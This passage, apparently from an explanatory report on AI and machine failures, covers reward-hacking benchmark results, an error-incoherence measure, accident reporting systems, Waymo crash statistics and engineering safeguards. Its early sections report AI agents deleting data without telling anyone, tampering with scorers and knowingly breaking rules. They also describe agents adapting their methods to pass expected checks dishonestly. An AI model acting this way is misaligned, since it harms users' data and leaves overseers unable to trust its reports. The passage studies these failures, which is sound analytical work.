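Other incidents seem to serve no purpose. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding tool wiped out a software company's database. The paper gives it as an example of AI failures that "seem random" and further no coherent goal. Losing the database helped nobody, including an agent trying to finish a coding task, so an erratic error is a plausible explanation.

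But an agent can also delete files as a shortcut. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The deletion achieved what the task asked for. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of unverified user reports, labels 622 of them as destructive actions, which could include both errors and shortcuts.

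An agent that deletes a database once in 1,000 attempts and an agent that deletes one every time it gets a certain error message can leave identical damage, so a company that loses its data can't tell from the loss which kind of agent it had.

### How much do models differ?

The best comparison of current models comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan repeated each scenario variant five times.

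The results range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
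| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the obstacles alone cannot explain the differences. How developers built or trained the models must matter a great deal, and a developer can evidently get the rate close to zero on tests like these. The rates may not carry over to other tasks. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in September 2026, found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI tested a different version from the one at the top of the table, in a much more aggressive kind of test and with its safeguards against cyberattacks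 turned off.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on a small task is a warning about tasks with higher stakes. InternetUA describes some support for this from research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Do the models know that they are cheating?

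Most of the available evidence suggests that agents understand the rules they break. If an agent broke a rule because it misunderstood it, the error could be consistent without a wrong objective, and clearer instructions would fix it.

METR (2025) read models' written reasoning during its own tests and concluded that the models were aware that cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its 2026 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five in the cybersecurity tests did. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The results are minimums because the automated monitor can miss cases. The Decoder reproduces examples in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action before taking it, and Claude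 Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made an exception for itself.

When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These answers are less clear evidence, because the models may have judged the rules differently from the people who wrote them or given the answer that made them look better. The reasoning a model writes during a run is more useful because it comes before the action, though it may omit some of what influenced that action.

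### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Reading an agent's reasoning is one way to look for a wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues instead run the same model on the same task many times and check whether its errors are consistent.

Suppose two models estimate the number of boxes on a shelf that holds 100. The first always outputs 110, an error of +10. The second outputs 110 in half its runs and 90 in the other half, so its error is sometimes +10 and sometimes −10. The squared error is 100 in every run, so both models have the same mean squared error of 100.

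The mean squared error can be split into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how far individual runs scatter around that average. The first model has an average error of +10 and no scatter, so its bias² is 100 and its variance is 0. The second has an average error of 0, so its bias² is 0, and its variance is 100. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A third model that errs by +10 in three runs out of four and by −10 in the fourth has an average error of +5. Its bias² is 25, its variance is 75, and its error-incoherence is 0.75.

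Hägele and colleagues add up the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. Statisticians traditionally study variance by retraining a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and repeat each question with a new random seed, and in some tests with different worked examples in the prompt. This makes the measure suitable for diagnosing a system that is already deployed.

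The researchers tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents had to repair real software and pass its tests. Other questions were about topics such as the model being switched off or having its objectives changed. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run.

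### Do longer reasoning and larger models make errors more erratic?

On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more erratic. They found the same on SWE-bench when they compared runs with many and few actions.

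Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily cause erratic errors. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A run may instead go on unusually long because the model has got lost.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that random deviations accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Accumulation alone is not enough, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each step adds a random error of +1 or −1, plus a consistent drift of 0.1. After n steps the variance is n, while the bias is 0.1n, so

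bias² = 0.01n²

After 10 steps the variance is 10 and bias² is 1. After 100 steps both are 100, and after 1,000 steps bias² is ten times the variance. In this example the errors become less erratic as the task gets longer. The experiments found the opposite, so real agents must differ from the example in some way. Later steps might worsen the effects of an early random choice, or agents might correct a steady drift more easily than a random slip. The paper does not test either explanation.

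The effect of model size depended on the experiment. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The pattern on GPQA was similar. Among the other model families the researchers checked, Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

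A more artificial experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. But these models were very small and had only one objective to learn.

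The paper also reports a survey in which people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations. One group ranked them by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explained their behaviour. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about future AI because it relied on the subjective impressions of 11 raters.

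### Can a deliberate failure look erratic?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will probably fail inconsistently on complex tasks, in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The cheating incidents seem to contradict this, partly because of what the measure counts.

Suppose an agent cheats on a given task with probability p. Score a run as 1 if it cheats and 0 if it does not, and take 0 as the correct result. The average error is p, so bias² is p². The mean squared error is also p, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. The variance is whatever is left, p − p², and

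error-incoherence = (p − p²) / p = 1 − p

By this formula, o3's 88% rate of tampering at chess gives an error-incoherence of 0.12, while o1-preview's 36% gives 0.64. o1-preview's failures therefore count as mostly erratic, although it presumably had the same goal as o3 in the runs where it tried to cheat. An agent that cheats in one run out of 100 would score 0.99, even if it spent hours planning in that run. The formula measures variation between runs, not how purposeful the agent was within each one.

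The formula also implies that a model becomes more "incoherent" on a given task when it cheats less often. Across many tasks, cheating less often can make the score rise or fall, because a few tasks that the model always fails may dominate the total. Suppose one model always cheats in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others, while another cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. Both have an average rate of 4%, close to that of the two Claude models in the table, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second of 0.96. A developer could fix the first model by studying one scenario, but the cause of the second model's cheating would be much harder to find.

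The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues wanted questions with clear correct answers because bias is only defined relative to a target. They divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that with a poorly specified training objective it would come to dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink.

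In the stock report example, a better agent will make fewer erratic errors, such as misreading tables or losing its place. But if the check still accepts some copied figures, the agent will also become better at copying convincingly. The findings on cheating and erratic errors are compatible because they come from different kinds of task. A science exam with an answer key leaves little room for the objective to be wrong, while OpenAI's broken test gave agents an objective they could reach only by cheating.

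The models in the paper are also much less capable than the agents in the 2026 incidents, so its measurements are more useful as an example of method than as evidence of how current agents behave.

### Running a failed task again

Repeated runs are still a useful first step for an investigator because they show which failures recur and require no access to the model's internals. They are much less useful for finding the cause of a recurring failure.

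Error-incoherence alone does not establish whether a system has a wrong objective. All three warehouse carts hit a worker every time one steps out 1.5 metres ahead, so each has an error-incoherence of 0, but only the cart with the badly designed score has a wrong objective. Similarly, a language model that always gives the wrong date for a battle may have learned a wrong date rather than a wrong objective. An agent that does have a wrong objective may look erratic if it cheats only when it happens to notice an opportunity.

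To learn more about the cause, the investigator has to change something between runs. Suppose the reporting agent copies last week's figure in all 30 of its runs. The investigator could repair the counting tool and run the task again. If the copying stops, the broken tool triggered it. The investigator could then break the tool again and add an instruction that old figures are unacceptable. If the agent now reports the gap, it may not have known what its users wanted. If it keeps copying, ignorance is a poor explanation and a wrong objective becomes the leading one. Anthropic's edited transcript was a test of this sort, and AISI's models had explicit rules from the beginning.

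Adding an instruction can mislead the investigator, because the agent may take it as a sign that somebody is checking. OpenAI's agents adapted their methods to a check they expected but still aimed to pass dishonestly. It would therefore help to include runs where the instruction is present but the agent has good reason to think nobody will verify the figures. If the copying returns in those runs, the agent was avoiding detection.

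Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If a failure occurs in 0.8% of runs, 30 runs have only about a 21% chance of including at least one, and an investigator would need 373 runs for a 95% chance. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 runs per question gave stable averages across a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for each individual question.

Investigators also cannot safely repeat a real incident, such as the deletion of a company's database, several hundred times. They have to rebuild the situation as a simulation, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra. The result then depends on whether the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in a real system, and the attacks during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that an agent can be wrong about which one it is in.

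## How often does each kind of failure occur?

Investigators can measure how often an AI agent fails by running its task several hundred times. They can't repeat accidents on roads, in factories or in hospitals this way, so they have to estimate how often these happen from records kept by companies, regulators and volunteers. These records count crashes, injuries and recalls reasonably well, but hardly any of them show whether the cause was a broken part, faulty code or a wrong objective. There is therefore no reliable overall figure for how often each kind of failure occurs.

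### Who must report, and what counts?

| Record | Who reports | What counts | Coded by cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports | Companies that NHTSA names | Crashes with automation on within the previous 30 seconds, above a threshold of harm | No |
| California disengagement reports | Companies testing automated cars | A test driver or the system ends automated driving because of a failure or for safety | In the company's own words |
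| OSHA severe injury reports | Employers under federal OSHA | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | By type of event, not by fault |
| FDA device recalls | Manufacturers | Corrections and removals that reduce a risk to health | Yes, by the FDA |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | Harm or near harm involving a deployed AI system | For some incidents |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody, since software collects news reports | Incidents and hazards in the news | By software |
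| MIT incident tracker | Nobody, since it reuses the AI Incident Database | The same incidents | By a language model |

NHTSA collects its crash data under an order it first issued in 2021. The order covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs a tow. Companies report lesser crashes of driverless vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or it was the only vehicle in the crash.

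NHTSA chose not to require companies to report near misses because the reports would add to their paperwork. The crash record therefore omits incidents in which a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA has to learn about these from complaints, the press, or the safety defect reports that companies must file separately.

NHTSA's published crash files have no field for the cause of a crash. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists fields such as the company, the type of road and the object the vehicle hit. Readers have to infer the cause from a written narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. Those three fields are probably the most useful for working out what went wrong.

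The reports still serve NHTSA's purpose, which is to find out where to investigate. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of self-driving cars, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas. All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* says that NHTSA suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", and that Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August to correct the software. Inappropriate assertiveness sounds like a problem with the system's priorities, and insufficient competence like a problem with its perception or planning. We can't tell from the number of crashes how much each contributed.

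California's records come closer to identifying causes, because companies that test automated cars there have had to file yearly reports describing what led to each disengagement. But a disengagement is usually a precaution, and a company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more of them than a reckless one. The requirement also covered only testing, not commercial service, so the records became less informative once robotaxis began carrying paying passengers.

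American employers must report severe injuries and deaths to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, and researchers search the descriptions for accidents involving robots. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving fixed robots and 23 involving mobile ones. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over those 26 years. The federal injury reports leave out states that run their own safety programmes, so the true number of injuries is higher. Injury reports also rarely establish whether a sensor had failed or the program was wrong.

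Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots arrived. They list hardware malfunctions and badly specified goals among the possible causes of accidental harm, but do not estimate what share of the harm each causes.

The FDA assigns each medical device recall a cause, such as software design or a faulty component. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls by late 2024, involving 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which describes the failure but doesn't identify the fault that caused it.

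The AI Incident Database covers the widest range of systems and has the loosest entry rules. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with a news story as evidence, and editors decide whether to accept it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) used 874 of the database's entries to check whether software developers worry about the failures that actually happen. The paper defines an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that causes immediate harm, and it includes weaknesses that attackers exploit. On that definition, a stuck sensor counts only if it makes the AI component misbehave.

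The database's counts also keep changing after the year is over. The 2024 edition of Stanford's *AI Index* reported 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, which implies about 149 for 2023. People had evidently kept adding old incidents, so the count for the most recent year is nearly always lower than it will be later.

### What shares have researchers attributed to each cause?

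Some researchers have sorted failures by cause themselves. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) classified 5,328 disengagements in California and attributed 64% to machine learning, meaning that the car had perceived the scene wrongly or had made a bad or late driving decision. The table sets their result beside the surgical-robot studies by Alemzadeh and Kirchner and their colleagues and the driving-software study by Garcia and colleagues. All of these studies predate 2025, and none describes the robotaxis or AI agents of 2026.

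| What the researchers sorted | Sample and period | Shares by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements of test cars (Banerjee and colleagues) | 5,328, 2014–2016 | Machine learning 64%, everything else 36% |
| Repaired bugs in driving software (Garcia and colleagues) | 499, up to 2020 | Wrongly implemented algorithms and wrong configurations, each more than 25% |
| Injuries in robotic surgery (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | 410, 2000–2012 | Device malfunction 62% |
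| Deaths in robotic surgery (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | 86, 2000–2012 | Risks of surgery 50%, patient's health 12%, human mistakes 7%, no usable cause 31% |
| Events with spine robots (Kirchner and colleagues) | 265, 2017–2021 | Hardware 9%, software 7%, misplaced screws 62%, imprecision 22% |

No study in the table has a category for a wrong objective, so some cases were probably counted in other categories. For example, if a test driver took over because the car kept cutting in front of people, Banerjee and colleagues would have counted that as a bad driving decision, even if the software was following its score perfectly. The rest never reached the researchers because nobody reported them.

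The table also covers hardware failures unevenly. The malfunction share is highest, at 62%, for surgical robots, which make few decisions that could go wrong. The study of driving software includes no hardware failures because it began with code changes.

### Why the shares cannot be pooled

An average over all the cases would mostly describe California test cars from a decade ago, which account for 81% of the 6,588 cases. Weighting each row equally would not give a useful average either, because the rows count different things. A disengagement may have prevented a crash, a repaired bug may never have affected anyone, and a reported death may be unrelated to the robot.

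Even within one industry, a share depends on which cases reach the record. Suppose a chain of warehouses has 20 injuries in a year, 10 from stuck sensors and 10 from carts whose score rewards speed. Managers report nine of the sensor injuries, because a technician found a broken part. They report only two of the others, because the carts passed inspection and it looked as if the workers had been careless. The record then attributes 9 of 11 injuries, or 82%, to hardware, though the true share is half. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the true numbers and r₁ and r₂ are the chances that someone reports each kind, the recorded share of the first is

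n₁r₁ / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂)

Nobody knows r₂ for objective mismatches, but it is probably low. The health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost affected many people before Obermeyer and colleagues examined it, and no individual patient had an incident to report. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users caused no malfunction and did well with users. A warehouse cart that drives too fast may cause only near misses for months, and NHTSA does not collect reports of near misses even for cars.

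Legal reporting requirements also affect the counts. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a driverless car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a reportable crash before a 2025 amendment to NHTSA's order. A fall in reports after the amendment took effect in June 2025 could therefore come entirely from the new threshold. Better equipment can raise the count, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Publicity also affects the number of reports, as it did with surgical robots, and databases built on news stories depend on it completely.

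Many of the records also lack a denominator. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far these travel. OSHA has no count of the hours people spend working near robots. The FDA study does have a denominator, but its figure of 60 recalled devices out of 950 is a share of models, so a model used in one hospital counts the same as one used everywhere.

### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

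Failure rates are much easier to estimate when mileage is available. Between 2021 and 2024, companies filed hundreds of reports of crashes involving driverless systems, a total that looks alarming without the mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied how the cars compared with human drivers.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each of the companies' narratives. According to IIHS, they discarded duplicates, then incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not really crashes, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted every crash that set off an airbag, but not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Only 22% of the 736 met this standard: 89 involved Waymo's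 cars, 50 Cruise's, 10 Zoox's and 10 other companies'.

A crash rate can be calculated only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its driverless mileage. Without mileage, Cruise's 50 crashes don't show how well its cars drove. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles, which is 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate in the same cities as 4.06. Allowing for chance in a count of only 64 crashes, Waymo's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, which is still far below the human rate.

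Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers more than five times the distance. It counts only crashes with more serious outcomes, because people report these most reliably.

| Type of crash | Source and period | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | IIHS, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
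| Airbag in any vehicle | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo says that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. With a 95% reduction, that implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If the 58 is right, chance variation in a count of 3 means the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

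The human figures are less certain than Waymo's because people do not report every crash. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to account for an estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it is based on national data and may not fit each city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons, if anything, understate the human rates.

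The choice of human benchmark strongly affects the results for San Francisco. Waymo's data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, the largest of any city. The IIHS study found a 35% reduction, the smallest of the three cities with plenty of data, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Waymo's own injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56), but its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, which may be more dangerous than others.

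Another possible explanation for the low IIHS figure is inconsistency in which crashes are reportable to the police, as Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests. If the police in one city record few minor crashes, its human drivers look safer than they are. Both studies still favour Waymo in San Francisco, but by very different margins.

### What do the critics say?

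Some of the objections are about who holds the data. Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates call Waymo's figures incomplete. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. IIHS largely agrees. Its study is independent of Waymo's analysis, but it had to get the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading crash narratives unsustainable as fleets grow, and the institute's president says the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

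These are good reasons to want better data, but they cast little doubt on the direction of the result. The 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had left out two of every three police-reportable crashes or driven a third of the miles it reported. Companies are legally required to report crashes and have a strong business reason to comply.

Streetsblog's headline makes a different objection, that human drivers set too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so a car that beats it may not beat a sober, attentive driver. Neither comparison shows how often each kind of failure occurs.

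The comparisons also have limits that better crash data would not remove. They apply only to Waymo and the years studied, and Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets, not the freeway closures behind several of its recalls. More importantly, a crash rate leaves out failures that don't cause crashes, such as when cars passed school buses or sat at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco blackout. A car that blocks an ambulance can also lead to a death without a crash. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on safety requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road.

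Jonathan Adkins, who runs an association of state highway safety offices, said in a statement published by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge robotaxis by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video. That is sound advice for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is much less useful for repairing them, because a single well-documented incident can reveal a fault that is not visible in an average over millions of miles.

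Breaking the rate down by type of crash partly helps to diagnose failures. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes account for about half of the remaining injury crashes, so it is sensible to look for improvements there. But the count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash, so in many of these crashes a person may have driven into the back of a robotaxi.

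### What do 272 experts expect?

When failures have not happened yet or leave no record, researchers can ask people what they expect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

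Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, out of the 24 in the MIT taxonomy. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

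On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. They gave misaligned AI, the category closest to objective mismatch, about a 17% chance, or 9% with precautions.

These numbers don't measure how often such failures occur. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. An average can also hide disagreement. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and the other two say 85%, the mean is 21%, an estimate none of them gave. The panel did disagree sharply about how likely the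 worst outcomes were.

The categories would not separate the causes even if the probabilities were exact. The study's definition of dangerous capabilities covers harm done through malicious people, misaligned systems or a failure in the AI system. The 24 figures also cannot simply be added, because one catastrophe could belong to several categories.

Saeri and colleagues report that their panel's average estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. If the panel put a risk at 20%, a platform forecast of 2% would still fall within that range.

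## Which safeguards work against which kind of failure?

A safeguard helps only if it does not share the defect it is supposed to catch. A second range sensor would have protected workers from cart (a), whose only sensor was stuck at 5 metres, but not from cart (b), whose code treated feet as metres, or cart (c), whose score rewarded speed. The table lists common safeguards and the limits of each.

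| Safeguard | How it works | Mainly works against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and voting | Several units do the same job and the majority wins | Random hardware faults | Faults that the units share |
| Error-correcting memory | Extra stored bits allow the memory to repair a flipped one | Bit flips in memory | Wrong arithmetic and wrong code |
| Watchdog timer | A separate timer restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it | Frozen programs | Programs that keep running but are wrong |
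| Testing | Engineers compare behaviour with expected results | Common software faults | Rare conditions and wrong expectations |
| Formal proof | Mathematics shows that code meets its specification for every input | Code that departs from its specification | A wrong specification |
| Staged updates | A few machines get a new version first | Faults that an update introduces | Behaviour that nobody counts |
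| Takeover controller | A small, checked program overrides a complex one | Faults and bad choices in the complex program | Hazards outside its rules or its sensors' view |
| Hazard analysis | Engineers work backwards from possible harm | Missing requirements | Hazards that nobody imagines |
| Explicit constraints | Fixed limits that no score can outweigh | Known gaps in an objective | Unlisted hazards |
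| Human review | A person approves or stops actions | Actions that look wrong to a person | Fast events and overloaded reviewers |
| Trials in real conditions | People watch the machine do its actual job | Gaps that ordinary use exposes | Rare events |

### Two channels that share a cause

Suppose a cart has two complete sensing channels and brakes if either detects a person. Each channel fails with a probability of 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000, in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is

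10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8

Real channels often share a power supply, a batch of parts or a dusty aisle. Suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both. If p is the chance that one channel fails and β is the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 5 × 10^−6 + 9 × 10^−9

The result is about 5 × 10^−6, or 500 times the figure for independent channels. A fleet of 1,000 carts running day and night would have a double failure roughly every eight days, compared with one every 11 years if the channels were independent.

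Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared 5%, so a third identical channel would barely help. Engineers can reduce the risk more by making the channels less alike, with separate power supplies or different kinds of sensor. Cutting β from 5% to 1% reduces the risk fivefold. For a wrong objective, β is 1, so the cart drives too fast just as often with two channels as with one, whether both channels feed one planner with cart (c)'s score or each has its own planner with that score.

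A cart can brake when its channels disagree. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers often fit three units and let the majority decide. This arrangement fails if any two units fail, and the probability of that is about 3 × 10^−8 if the units are independent. That is three times the probability for the braking cart, but the aircraft can keep flying with one bad unit. The software must also combine the readings correctly. Qantas flight 72 dived even though two of its three angle-of-attack units were working.

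Error-correcting memory and watchdog timers protect smaller parts of the system. A common kind of error-correcting memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. It would repair the cart's 2-metre braking threshold if a stray particle turned it into zero. A watchdog would not detect that error, because the program would keep running and resetting the timer on schedule.

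### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Two copies of a program share every fault. N-version programming, proposed in 1978 as a solution, has separate teams write several programs from one specification. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that how much this helps depends on how independently the versions fail.

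*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same requirements. Each version had to pass 200 typical inputs before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

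Programs can fail together even if their programmers never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 1% of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000, so independence predicts that two versions will fail together on 1 in 100 million. They actually fail together on

1% × 1% × 1% = 1 input in a million

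which is 100 times as often. Two versions are still 100 times better than one in this example. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against multiplying failure rates, and much weaker evidence against writing several versions. Knight and Leveson themselves concluded that engineers should use the method "with care" and allow for dependent errors.

The method's main drawback used to be cost, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did. Whether people or models write the code, every version follows the same specification, so an omission there affects all of them.

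### What can tests and proofs establish?

Testing finds common faults well but is poor at ruling out rare ones. If a system has run for t hours without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/t per hour, at 95% confidence. To show that a cart fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need 30,000 hours without a failure, which 1,000 carts can provide in 30 hours. Aircraft engineers commonly aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that by testing would take 1,000 machines about 340 years, with no changes to the software during that time.

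Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at the level life-critical software requires. They also point out that engineers cannot solve this by testing two versions separately and multiplying their failure rates, because no experiment can confirm that the versions fail independently when failures are so rare.

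A formal proof covers every input instead of a sample. It would reveal the error if a programmer wrote "and" where the specification required braking if either sensor detected something. Cart (c) would still pass, because it meets its specification. Proof also works poorly on learned components. Khlaaf explains that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot deduce its behaviour from the design as they can with ordinary code.

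Engineers can instead leave the complex part unproved and put a small, conventional program in charge of it. For the cart, this takeover controller could check before every move that

v²/2a + vt < d

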